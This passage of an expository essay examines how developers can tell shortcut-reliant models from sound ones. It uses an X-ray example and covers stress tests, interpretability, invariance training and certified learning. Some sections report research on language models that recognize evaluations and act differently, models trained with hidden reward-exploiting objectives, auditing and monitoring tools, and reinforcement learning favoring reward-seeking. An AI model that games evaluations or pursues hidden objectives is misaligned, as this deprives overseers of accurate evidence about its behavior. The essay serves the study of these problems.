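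Anthropic has looked for such effects inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company's tools linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a developer cannot correct for the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

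Developers can try to make tests harder to recognize. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI starts with real conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. These conversations also cover situations test designers might not have thought of. But they may carry traces of the older model that took part in them. Li and colleagues found that the model that originally wrote a conversation still affected how test-like it seemed after they replaced its last nine messages.

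*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this approach is limited because confirming that a test measures what a model would do in deployment requires data from deployment. Hsu and Arnesen had such data because people were already using the models they studied. A developer deciding whether to release a new model does not have such data yet.

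## What looking inside the model can establish

A stress test can reveal a shortcut only if someone thinks of the right input. A developer would paste scanner marks onto clear films only if they already suspected that the model relies on the marks. Looking inside the model seems to offer a way around this. If developers could see which features a model uses, they might find shortcuts no one had suspected, without having to guess which inputs would expose them.

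### Covid detectors and the letters on the film

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used the methods behind several published Covid-19 detectors to train their own, then looked for shortcuts in them. The 408 positive X-rays in their main collection came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as the scanner marks did in the invented archive. The detectors did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

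That drop suggested shortcuts but did not identify them. To find them, the researchers made saliency maps of the films. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs as important, but also the edges of the film and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained separate networks to turn negative films into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed the letters too.

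The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative film. The odds of Covid that the detector assigned rose by a factor of about a million for the negative film and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of those swaps raised the negative film's odds more than swapping the letters did, and none lowered the positive film's odds as much.

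The letter swap supplied most of the evidence. It is a matched-pair test, and a detector that ignored the letters would not have reacted so much more strongly to them than to random patches. A saliency map adds less evidence the more often such maps highlight the letters in detectors that ignore them, and DeGrave and colleagues had no such detectors to check. The networks that transformed films were even less direct evidence, because they show how the two sources differ whether or not a detector uses the difference.

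The maps were useful because they suggested which edits to try. A suggestion doesn't have to be reliable if a good test follows it, since a wrong one wastes only the time spent on the test. Vandenburgh recommends using explanations in much this way, to search for similar cases in which the model would be wrong. But a developer who concludes that a model is sound because a map shows nothing suspicious has no further test to rely on, and so needs to know how often maps fail to show a shortcut.

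DeGrave and colleagues also found a reason not to rely only on accuracy at a new hospital. Networks could learn to recognize a patient's sex from an X-ray and still do so at other hospitals. If more men than women had Covid at both the training hospital and the new one, a detector could pass the test at the new hospital partly by recognizing men. It might then fail at a third hospital where the proportions differed.

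According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team audited hundreds of models because randomness in training can produce a range of them. Auditing only one might have revealed little about the others.

### When the user does not know what to look for

Researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know to measure how often explanations mislead. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such models on hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added an artifact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the artifact if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. They counted a model as normal if each artifact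 moved fewer than 10%.

They tested three families of explanation:

- Feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, gives each pixel a score for its contribution to the output.
- Concept activation measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as "hospital tag".
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an output.

When the tag was in the image, attribution maps usually highlighted it for models that relied on it, but they often highlighted it for normal models too. The researchers scored each map on its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. For hand X-rays, the four attribution methods averaged 0.65 to 0.81 on models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 on models that didn't. For dogs, the simplest method scored slightly higher on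 the normal models, at 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a model relied on it.

Concept activation did not raise these false alarms. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes only when the user thought to test for them, and it did not detect reliance on the blur. Scores for ordinary medical concepts did not show that anything was wrong.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group received a warning about possible artifacts. The table shows the median ratings.

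| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the shortcut model. Explanations without a warning made people less enthusiastic about it, but their median of 3 was closer to indecision than to rejection. The X-ray developer who has never thought about scanners is like the people who received no warning.

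### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They suspected that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than people notice, so they replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each of three artifacts, they used simple computer-generated pictures of shapes to train 100 models that relied on the artifact and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to distinguish the two groups using explanations from 140 of the 200 models, and tested it on explanations from the other 60, where guessing would be right half the time.

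The classifier did better than guessing with every kind of explanation. Using saliency maps, it was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of pictures, depending on the artifact. On the other set, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for pictures that did not contain the artifact and belonged to classes unrelated to it. A person looking at those maps would see nothing unusual. The classifier did worst with concept-based explanations, at 57% to 74%.

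This shows that the information exists, but a developer could not easily use it. The classifier had to be trained on models already labeled as relying on the same artifact, and a developer who could supply 70 models known to rely on scanner marks would not need help discovering the marks. The two groups of models were also trained on different pictures, some with the artifact and some without, so the classifier may have detected traces of the training data as well as reliance on the artifact. All 20 X-ray checkpoints were trained on one archive, so any such traces would be the same in each.

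If the X-ray developer had a classifier that was right 80% of the time for both sound and shortcut checkpoints, a checkpoint being classified as sound would have a likelihood ratio of 4. That result would raise the probability that the checkpoint is sound from 0.6 to about 0.86, slightly more than one passed stress test did in the earlier calculation.

Later work looked at models whose scores really were close. Spieker and colleagues' study of driving scenes found that the explanations of similarly accurate models disagreed substantially. Either the models worked differently or the explanations were unreliable. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tried to find out which, using models that predict house prices and wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best model's, 16 for houses and 27 for wine, and explained them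 with two common attribution methods, SHAP and LIME.

SHAP ranked different features first for two models in 10% to 12% of comparisons. The researchers then changed those features to test whether each model was more sensitive to its own top-ranked feature. The test failed in 76% of these cases for houses and 66% for wine, so most of the differences between explanations did not match differences in the models' behavior. LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for every model, and it is unclear whether the models were that similar or LIME failed to detect the differences. A developer who compared two tied checkpoints by their explanations could therefore see a difference that isn't there, and perhaps also miss a real one.

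### Many accounts of one network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a network carries out, not just a score for each input. They look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that does a particular job, and try to explain what each piece of it computes. To test an explanation, they can run the circuit alone and check whether it gives the same answers as the network. They can also change a value inside the network and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

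Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests leave only one account of how a model computes its output. They trained a tiny network on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

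The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit. Eighty-five circuits reproduced its answers perfectly, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps. The researchers then searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. Together, the two methods produced roughly 45,700 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other small networks, none had exactly one circuit interpretation, and larger networks tended to have more.

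Something similar happens in language models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a key to". They searched for circuits that could do the task alone, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the circuits were right every time, though each used less than 4% of the model's connections and the two shared only 96. Removing either circuit from the full model cut its accuracy to about 46%. A researcher who had found only one of them could easily have mistaken it for the model's only mechanism for the task.

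One response is that such circuits are different samples of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of their performance. The same tests can detect a difference, since they found one in small models trained to follow two separate rules.

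In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that this holds in general. Mahale analyzed GPT-2 on the same sentence task with thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits' agreement in function was also barely better than chance. Even when the statements named only the layers and the circuits were of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed. Random circuits disagreed 38% of the time, so the method did find something, but not enough for two auditors to expect the same result.

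Both studies may be right, because Makou and colleagues kept the method of analysis fixed and varied the words, while Mahale varied the method.

Some philosophers and researchers doubt that a unique account of a network is a reasonable goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that biological mechanisms rarely have a single correct level of description either, and that accounts of a network should be judged by how well they support prediction and intervention. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls the lack of uniqueness a necessary drawback, because comparing two interpretations requires fixing a level of detail, and one circuit can have a different interpretation at each level.

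The X-ray developer can accept much of this, because the developer doesn't need to identify a unique algorithm. All the accounts of the XOR network give the same output for every pair of inputs. Likewise, ten accounts of a checkpoint could differ on which layer detects the patches and still all imply that the marks never change a diagnosis.

The lack of uniqueness does matter when the accounts disagree about unfamiliar inputs. A checkpoint that reports pneumonia when it detects *either* patches or marks might contain one circuit that detects the patches and another that detects the marks. On archive images, where patches and marks always appear together, either circuit alone would reproduce all of the checkpoint's answers. A researcher who found the patch circuit first, and tested it only on the archive, would conclude that the checkpoint is sound, but at the new hospital the checkpoint would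 report pneumonia in every patient. An explanation tested only on the archive can be as underdetermined as the choice of model, and testing on films with marks but no patches would resolve both problems.

### Using a feature without being misled by it

Even if inspection revealed every input that enters a model's calculations, developers still would not know whether the model will generalize. In Vandenburgh's toy model, for example, $z = x + 0.3xy$, and the model reports that $x$ is 1 when $z$ is above 0.5. The irrelevant input $y$ changes $z$ but never changes the answer.

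| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Model reports $x = 1$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | Yes |

Integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested, would still give $y$ some of the credit in the last row. It moves both inputs gradually from 0 to 1 and adds up each one's effect on $z$ along the way, which gives 1.15 to $x$ and 0.15 to $y$. The credit to $y$ is accurate because $y$ does raise $z$, but it doesn't mean that $y$ can cause a mistake.

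A larger attribution does not mean a greater danger either. If we replace 0.3 with any number $c$, so that $z = x + cxy$, then in the last row $x$ gets $1 + c/2$ and $y$ gets $c/2$. The model makes a mistake only if $1 + c$ is 0.5 or less. With $c = 5$, the irrelevant input $y$ gets about 42% of the credit, but the model is never wrong. With $c = -0.6$, $y$ gets only 30% of the total absolute attribution, but the model is wrong whenever both inputs are 1.

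Whether $y$ is harmless also depends on the values it can take. If $y$ could be $-2$ in deployment, the original model would compute $z = 0.4$ when $x$ is 1 and give the wrong answer. Similarly, scanner marks might be too faint to change a checkpoint's diagnosis at the first hospital but bright enough at another to outweigh the evidence from the lungs.

A model can also fail while using only the right feature. A checkpoint that relies entirely on the patches might miss them if the new scanner makes darker images. Knowing which features a model uses therefore answers only part of the developer's question. Vandenburgh concludes that an explanation highlighting an irrelevant feature is only defeasible evidence of a problem, which further evidence can overturn. Nobody can work out which inputs cause mistakes by reading the weights of a large network, as anyone could with a short formula, so the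 developer has to return to testing.

### Readable neurons and hidden objectives

Inspection could matter even more for language models, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. The paper disputes researchers' earlier assumption that most individual neurons mix unrelated concepts and are therefore unreadable.

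We can know what a readable neuron responds to without knowing how it affects an answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration by Goodfire using a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When the researchers removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers made little difference.

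Yavuz did not test those 18 neurons, but similar experiments on smaller models show how such evidence can mislead. In one, a model chose between two capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced their values with values from other capital questions, the model's preference did not change. The neurons had nearly the same activity whatever the question, so they seemed to supply a constant signal that the model needed, with no information about the country. A developer who silenced neurons in the X-ray checkpoint and saw its performance fall could likewise wrongly conclude that those neurons carry information about the lungs.

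In riddles like the one about Scar, Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer was the riddle's intermediate step, here Simba. This often made the model prefer the intermediate answer, and a few of the 12 were usually enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. So finding one group of neurons that controls an answer does not rule out others that also do.

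Auditing studies measure more directly whether inspectors can find what they are looking for. In the best-known one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to give whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly, including answers that exploit the reward models' flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included behavioral tests, searches of the data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into more readable parts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

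This is encouraging because the successful teams found something nobody had described to them. But they could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed. All four teams studied the same model, which did have a hidden objective, so the study didn't measure how often a team would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

Later studies used AI agents as auditors, which makes many more trials possible. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent working alone solved the same auditing problem in 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a set of 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Tools for inspecting a model's internals sometimes helped the auditing agent, but the agent did best with tools that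 only sent prompts to the model. Some tools that produced good evidence by themselves did not help the agent reach the right conclusion.

Developers already use inspection. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team is giving up the aim of fully explaining neural networks to focus on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Full explanation has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better, and the company runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Such a monitor can still be worth running, because an alarm may lead someone to a problem they would have missed. The X-ray developer needs a more reliable monitor, because they want to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence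 that the checkpoint is sound.

### A measured rate of telling tied models apart

What the developer needs is an inspection method with known error rates on tied models. A trial could measure them as follows:

1. Train many models with one pipeline and keep those that validation cannot tell apart.
2. Sort them into sound and shortcut models by their behavior on labeled inputs from the conditions of deployment, and keep the results secret.
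3. Ask inspectors to judge each model without telling them what the shortcut is, or whether there is one.
4. Count how many shortcut models they accept and how many sound models they reject.
5. Give other inspectors the same time but only the models' answers, to see what looking inside adds.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Cardozo and colleagues measured error rates on unseen models, but their classifier had learned from examples of the same shortcut. Marks and colleagues kept the objective secret but used only one model. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned would suit this design, because they tied in validation but differed widely on sentences with swapped words. An inspector could try to predict each copy's accuracy on those sentences without running the copy on any of them.

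How much an acceptance should raise a developer's confidence depends on how often inspectors reject sound models and how often they accept shortcut models. If inspectors accept 90% of sound models and 10% of shortcut models, an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the X-ray developer's confidence from 0.6 to about 0.93. If they accept only half of the sound models and still 10% of the shortcut models, an acceptance raises it to about 0.88. If they accept every model, it stays at 0.6, however detailed their reports are.

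The trial would also have to be large. If inspectors accepted every sound model and rejected all 30 shortcut models, their true rate of missing shortcuts could still be nearly one in ten. At that rate, the developer's confidence that an accepted model was sound would be about 0.94. To support a confidence of 0.99, inspectors would have to reject all of about 200 shortcut models. Even then, the rate would apply only to shortcuts like those in the trial. Inspectors who did well on hospital tags and scanner marks might still do badly with a diffuse shortcut such as a blurred background.

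## What guarantees about training can establish

Stress tests and inspection give a developer evidence about one checkpoint, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend reading a stress-test result as applying only to that checkpoint, not to the method that produced it. The X-ray developer could also try to change the pipeline so that no seed produces a checkpoint that relies on the scanner marks. If that worked, the sound share would be close to one, and the developer could use any of the tied checkpoints.

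Counting sound checkpoints is a slow way to show that a pipeline has this property. As with the edited films, it takes about 300 successes with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and here each success requires a training run. An argument that no seed can produce a model that uses the shortcut covers all the seeds at once, if its premises are true.

### Removing the feature

The simplest method is to remove the shortcut from the data. D'Amour and colleagues tried this with their kidney-injury model, whose risk estimates depended partly on the time of day staff took blood samples. A version trained without the timestamps performed just as well on held-out records.

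When a problem is underspecified and some of the tied models already ignore the timestamps, ruling out the rest does not lower the validation score. D'Amour and colleagues expect this to hold for constraints in general when underspecification is the main problem. They cite work by Kellie Webster and colleagues, who reduced BERT's reliance on gender stereotypes with little or no loss of accuracy. Under structural mismatch, by contrast, removing the shortcut lowers the validation score. If the X-ray developer blacked out the corners and accuracy fell from 94% to 90%, that would suggest the model had been getting information from the marks that it could not get from the lungs.

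An unchanged score is harder to interpret. If the second scanner also made films slightly brighter, blacking out the corners would remove the marks but not the information they carried, and a checkpoint that relied on brightness would still score 94%. Likewise, a kidney-injury model without timestamps might partly recover the time of day from the tests staff had ordered. Removing a shortcut therefore guarantees that a model uses sound features only if the remaining data contain no substitute for it and no other shortcut.

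Developers can also keep the feature and break its link with the answer. Suppose the X-ray developer picks a tenth of the archive at random and adds or erases the marks on those films by tossing a coin. A checkpoint that relies on the marks will get about half of these films right, so its overall accuracy drops to

$$0.9 \times 0.94 + 0.1 \times 0.50 \approx 0.90$$

while a checkpoint that reads the lungs stays at 94%. On 2,000 validation films treated in the same way, the gap is about 88 images. The models no longer tie, and ordinary validation now favors the sound ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues saw a similar effect in training when they gave one digit in ten a random hue.

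### Training for invariance across environments

A developer can remove a shortcut only if someone has identified it. *Invariance training* is meant to avoid shortcuts that nobody has identified. It uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and favors features whose link to the answer is the same in all of them.

In a small example, half the patients at each of three hospitals (A, B and C) have pneumonia. The developer has diagnosed films from A and B and wants to deploy the model at C, where every film has marks. The table shows how often each feature, used alone, gives the right diagnosis.

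| Feature | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Marks | 99% | 95% | 50% |

Ordinary training on the pooled films from A and B would rely heavily on the marks, which predict correctly 97% of the time on average. A film with marks has a 99% chance of showing pneumonia at A but a 95% chance at B, so no single estimate based on the marks is best at both hospitals. A film with patches has a 94% chance at either. The difference between A and B shows that the link between marks and pneumonia can change, even though the marks are the better predictor at both hospitals.

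Martin Arjovsky and colleagues turned this idea into a training objective, invariant risk minimization, in 2019. They treat a network as a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features, followed by a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$, training looks for

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimizes } R^e(\,\cdot \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

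The condition excludes any representation for which different environments would need different classifiers. This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the researchers used a penalty that approximates it.

The researchers tested invariance training on colored digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. They deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the pictures, so even a model that recognized every digit by its shape would be right only 75% of the time. Color agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Test accuracy was about 17% with ordinary training and about 67% with invariance training.

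This success depends on having environments that differ in the right way. If A and B both sent patients with cloudy patches to a second scanner, the marks would be as invariant as the patches. The X-ray archive comes from a single hospital, so its developer couldn't use this method at all.

Even two hospitals that differ may not be enough. Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski showed why in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). Suppose there are two shortcuts, marks and brightness, and define a shortcut's strength as the gap between its average values in sick and healthy patients. The marks have strength 3 at A and 1 at B, while brightness has strength 1 at A and 3 at B. Neither is invariant, but their sum has strength 4 at both hospitals. If the random variation is also the same at both, a model that relies on the sum meets the invariance condition using only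 shortcuts. A third hospital with strengths 2 and 4 would expose the model's reliance on shortcuts, because the sum there would have strength 6.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of the data, that this problem is general. When the classifier and representation are linear, the developer needs more training environments than there are independent shortcut features. With fewer, a model that uses only shortcuts can satisfy the condition and may even have a lower training error than the sound model. Their result for flexible, nonlinear models is worse. They constructed a model that nearly satisfies the condition in every training environment but behaves like an ordinarily trained one on data far enough from the training data, where invariance was supposed to help.

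Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz tested such methods more widely in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared fourteen algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions, and none beat carefully tuned ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Part of the difficulty was choosing which trained model to use. Every algorithm has settings, such as how heavily to penalize a lack of invariance, and each combination of settings and stage of training gives another candidate. On the colored digits, invariance training averaged about 68% accuracy when the researchers chose among candidates using labeled data from the test environment, but only about 52% when they used validation data from the training environments. Validation favored candidates that relied on color, because color predicted the training labels better than shape did.

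Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model. A developer who turned to invariance training because validation could not identify a sound model therefore faces the same problem again when choosing among models trained with different penalties.

### Training models to differ, then choosing

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) accepted that choosing among models requires outside information, and tried to produce better models to choose from. Ordinary training with 20 seeds may give 20 models that all rely on the same easy shortcut, so Teney and colleagues train several models together and penalize any two for responding to the same small changes in an image. If one X-ray model relied on the corners of the image, the penalty would push another toward the lungs.

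With this penalty alone, the models differed only trivially, each relying on a few isolated pixels. The researchers therefore added a second penalty that discourages sensitivity to changes that would not appear in natural images. This second penalty requires a sample of unlabeled images, ideally including the kind expected in deployment.

They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, such as a digit and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the correct label, so a model could use any of them. In each of four tests, only one picture did. Ordinary training produced models that used only the easiest picture, a handwritten digit, and scored near chance when the digit was uninformative. Using eight deliberately different models, some additional training and a step that combined the best models gave an average accuracy of 85.4% over the four tests, compared with 85.5%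 for models trained directly on data from each test.

The researchers also used Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images on which models with equal validation scores had diverged widely. Starting from the features of one trained network, they retrained only its final classifier. The ordinary version correctly classified 68.4% of images from an unseen hospital. The best of 12 diverse versions, after the same extra steps, reached 82.5%. But the penalty for similarity spread the models' accuracies in both directions, so some did worse than the ordinary version. Accuracy on familiar images did not predict which versions were better, and the best model for one new hospital was usually not the best for another.

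Reaching 82.5% requires picking the best model every time, which may be fairly realistic. Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, and found that accuracy on this labeled sample had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the test hospital. A developer who can get labels from the place of deployment may not need many.

The method raises the chance that at least one candidate is sound, but it does not raise the sound share and could lower it. The developer therefore needs a better test to choose among the candidates. Suppose only one of 12 diverse X-ray models is sound, and a stress test passes every sound model and 5% of the others. A model that passes would have only about a 65% chance of being sound, compared with 97% when the same test follows a pipeline with a sound share of 60%.

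### Fixing the concepts a model must use

Developers can also decide in advance what a model may compute with. In a concept bottleneck, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first estimates human-readable concepts and then derives its answer from those estimates. An X-ray model could score an image for "cloudy patches", "fluid" and "enlarged heart", and a short formula would turn the scores into a diagnosis. If the formula has no term for scanner marks, the marks seem unable to affect the answer.

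*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, extends this approach to language models. Its authors compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "tourism" or "ranked-choice ballot counting", and used it to annotate over a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of concepts just before its output. The score $\ell_y$ of each possible next token $y$ is an exact sum,

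$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts do not account for. Unlike an explanation produced after training, this sum is the calculation the model actually performs. A developer can also reduce a concept's influence by editing its term, without retraining.

The concept layer seems to have fairly small drawbacks. It takes up 4% of the model's 8 billion parameters. When the team trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power, the layer made them slightly worse at prediction, but the gap did not grow with scale. Several measures of interpretability improved, including how accurately the models identified concepts. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.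 That comparison is weaker evidence of the layer's effect, because the models also differed in many other ways.

The design guarantees the form of the model's calculations. Another seed would give different weights, but the concepts and the way they add up would be the same, so a developer could compare two tied models term by term. Either model could still give a large weight to a concept that will cause errors in deployment. The developer still has to decide which concepts are sound and check how much of each answer comes from the remainder $\rho$.

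A concept's label may also be incomplete. The Guide Labs team gives the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. If a developer removed the variable, the output would change exactly as predicted, but the developer could not know from the label that they had also removed information about gender.

Leakage would be especially serious in the X-ray archive, where patches and marks always appear together. If radiologists tagged each film for the presence of patches, their tags would also match the presence of marks exactly. A network could therefore learn to detect the marks and label them "cloudy patches", and the original problem would recur in the concept layer. To solve it, the radiologists would have to outline the patches on the films, or tag films from a hospital where one feature often appears without the other.

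### Certifying accuracy or declining to answer

Removal, invariance and concept layers can all fail without warning. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan studied learners that can give a warning. Such a learner receives labeled examples from the training distribution and unlabeled ones from deployment, then either returns a classifier with a certificate of its accuracy in deployment or declines to return one. So that it cannot always decline, it must return a classifier with high probability when deployment inputs follow the same distribution as training inputs.

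A short calculation shows how unlabeled data can support a certificate. Let $f$ be a function in the class $F$ that does well at both hospitals, and let $h$ be any function that ties with it on the training data. At the new hospital,

$$\text{error}(h) \le \text{error}(f) + P(h \ne f)$$

because $h$ can be wrong only where $f$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The developer doesn't know which function is $f$. But unlabeled films are enough to estimate the largest disagreement between *any* two tied functions, and $P(h \ne f)$ cannot exceed that. If the largest disagreement is small, every tied function will do nearly as well as $f$, and the choice among them hardly matters.

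The rules "patches" and "marks" fit the archive equally well. On films from a hospital with the same routine as the first, they never disagree, so the learner can certify an error of about 6%. At the new hospital, where every film has marks and one patient in five is ill, they disagree on roughly four films in five, so the learner does not certify an error rate. Unlike agreement within an ensemble, the bound covers every function in $F$ that fits the archive, including those that no seed produced.

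Searching all those functions is usually impractical. Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms that avoid the search for some simple classes, including decision trees and halfspaces (rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold), when the training inputs follow a simple distribution such as a bell curve. The algorithms compare statistics of the training and deployment inputs, such as the averages of products of several variables, and decline if these statistics differ too much.

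The early versions of these learners could decline because of a tiny shift. In 2024 Surbhi Goel, Abhishek Shetty, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan gave versions that tolerate moderate shifts, and others that decline only on particular inputs. In 2025 Gautam Chandrasekaran and colleagues obtained the first efficient results for neural networks, including a fast algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. The developer can't yet get a certificate of this kind for an image network like the X-ray checkpoints, because it has many layers and the pixels of a chest film do not follow a bell curve.

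Even a practical version would have to assume that some function in $F$ does well at both hospitals, which unlabeled films can't show. The certificate protects against a change in the films, but not a change in what they indicate. Suppose the films at a third hospital look just like those in the archive, but the cloudiness there usually comes from heart failure. The tied functions would agree, so the learner would issue its certificate, and the diagnoses would often be wrong.

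### Which traits reinforcement learning favors

For language models, developers would like a similar argument that reinforcement learning does not produce unwanted tendencies, or at least a way to predict which ones it will produce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for this, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts, for example, that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward for its own sake.

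If that is right, more varied training can discourage some shortcuts and favor others. Films from more hospitals make it harder for a model to rely on one hospital's marks. But working out what the grader rewards succeeds in every task that has a reward, so reward-seeking is invariant across the training environments, just as an intended strategy is.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model. Enough diversity in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare, though the rarer it is at first, the more diversity is needed. The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) did not find this effect when applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement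 learning. A null result with this method is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can spread without anyone rewarding it. They use the Price equation, which biologists devised to describe natural selection. Give each response a score $s$ for how strongly it shows the trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training update changes the response's probability. If the score of a given response does not change, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

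$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Suppose 20% of a model's responses follow a user's mistaken hint, and an update makes each of those responses 1.1 times as likely. The share rises to 22%, and the covariance equals the increase, 0.02. The covariance is the same whether the update favored these responses because they followed the hint or because they had something else in common.

The researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with hints that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The equation closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model as training progressed. In a separate simulation with identical rewards, a trait became more common if it correlated positively with good answers and less common if it correlated negatively.

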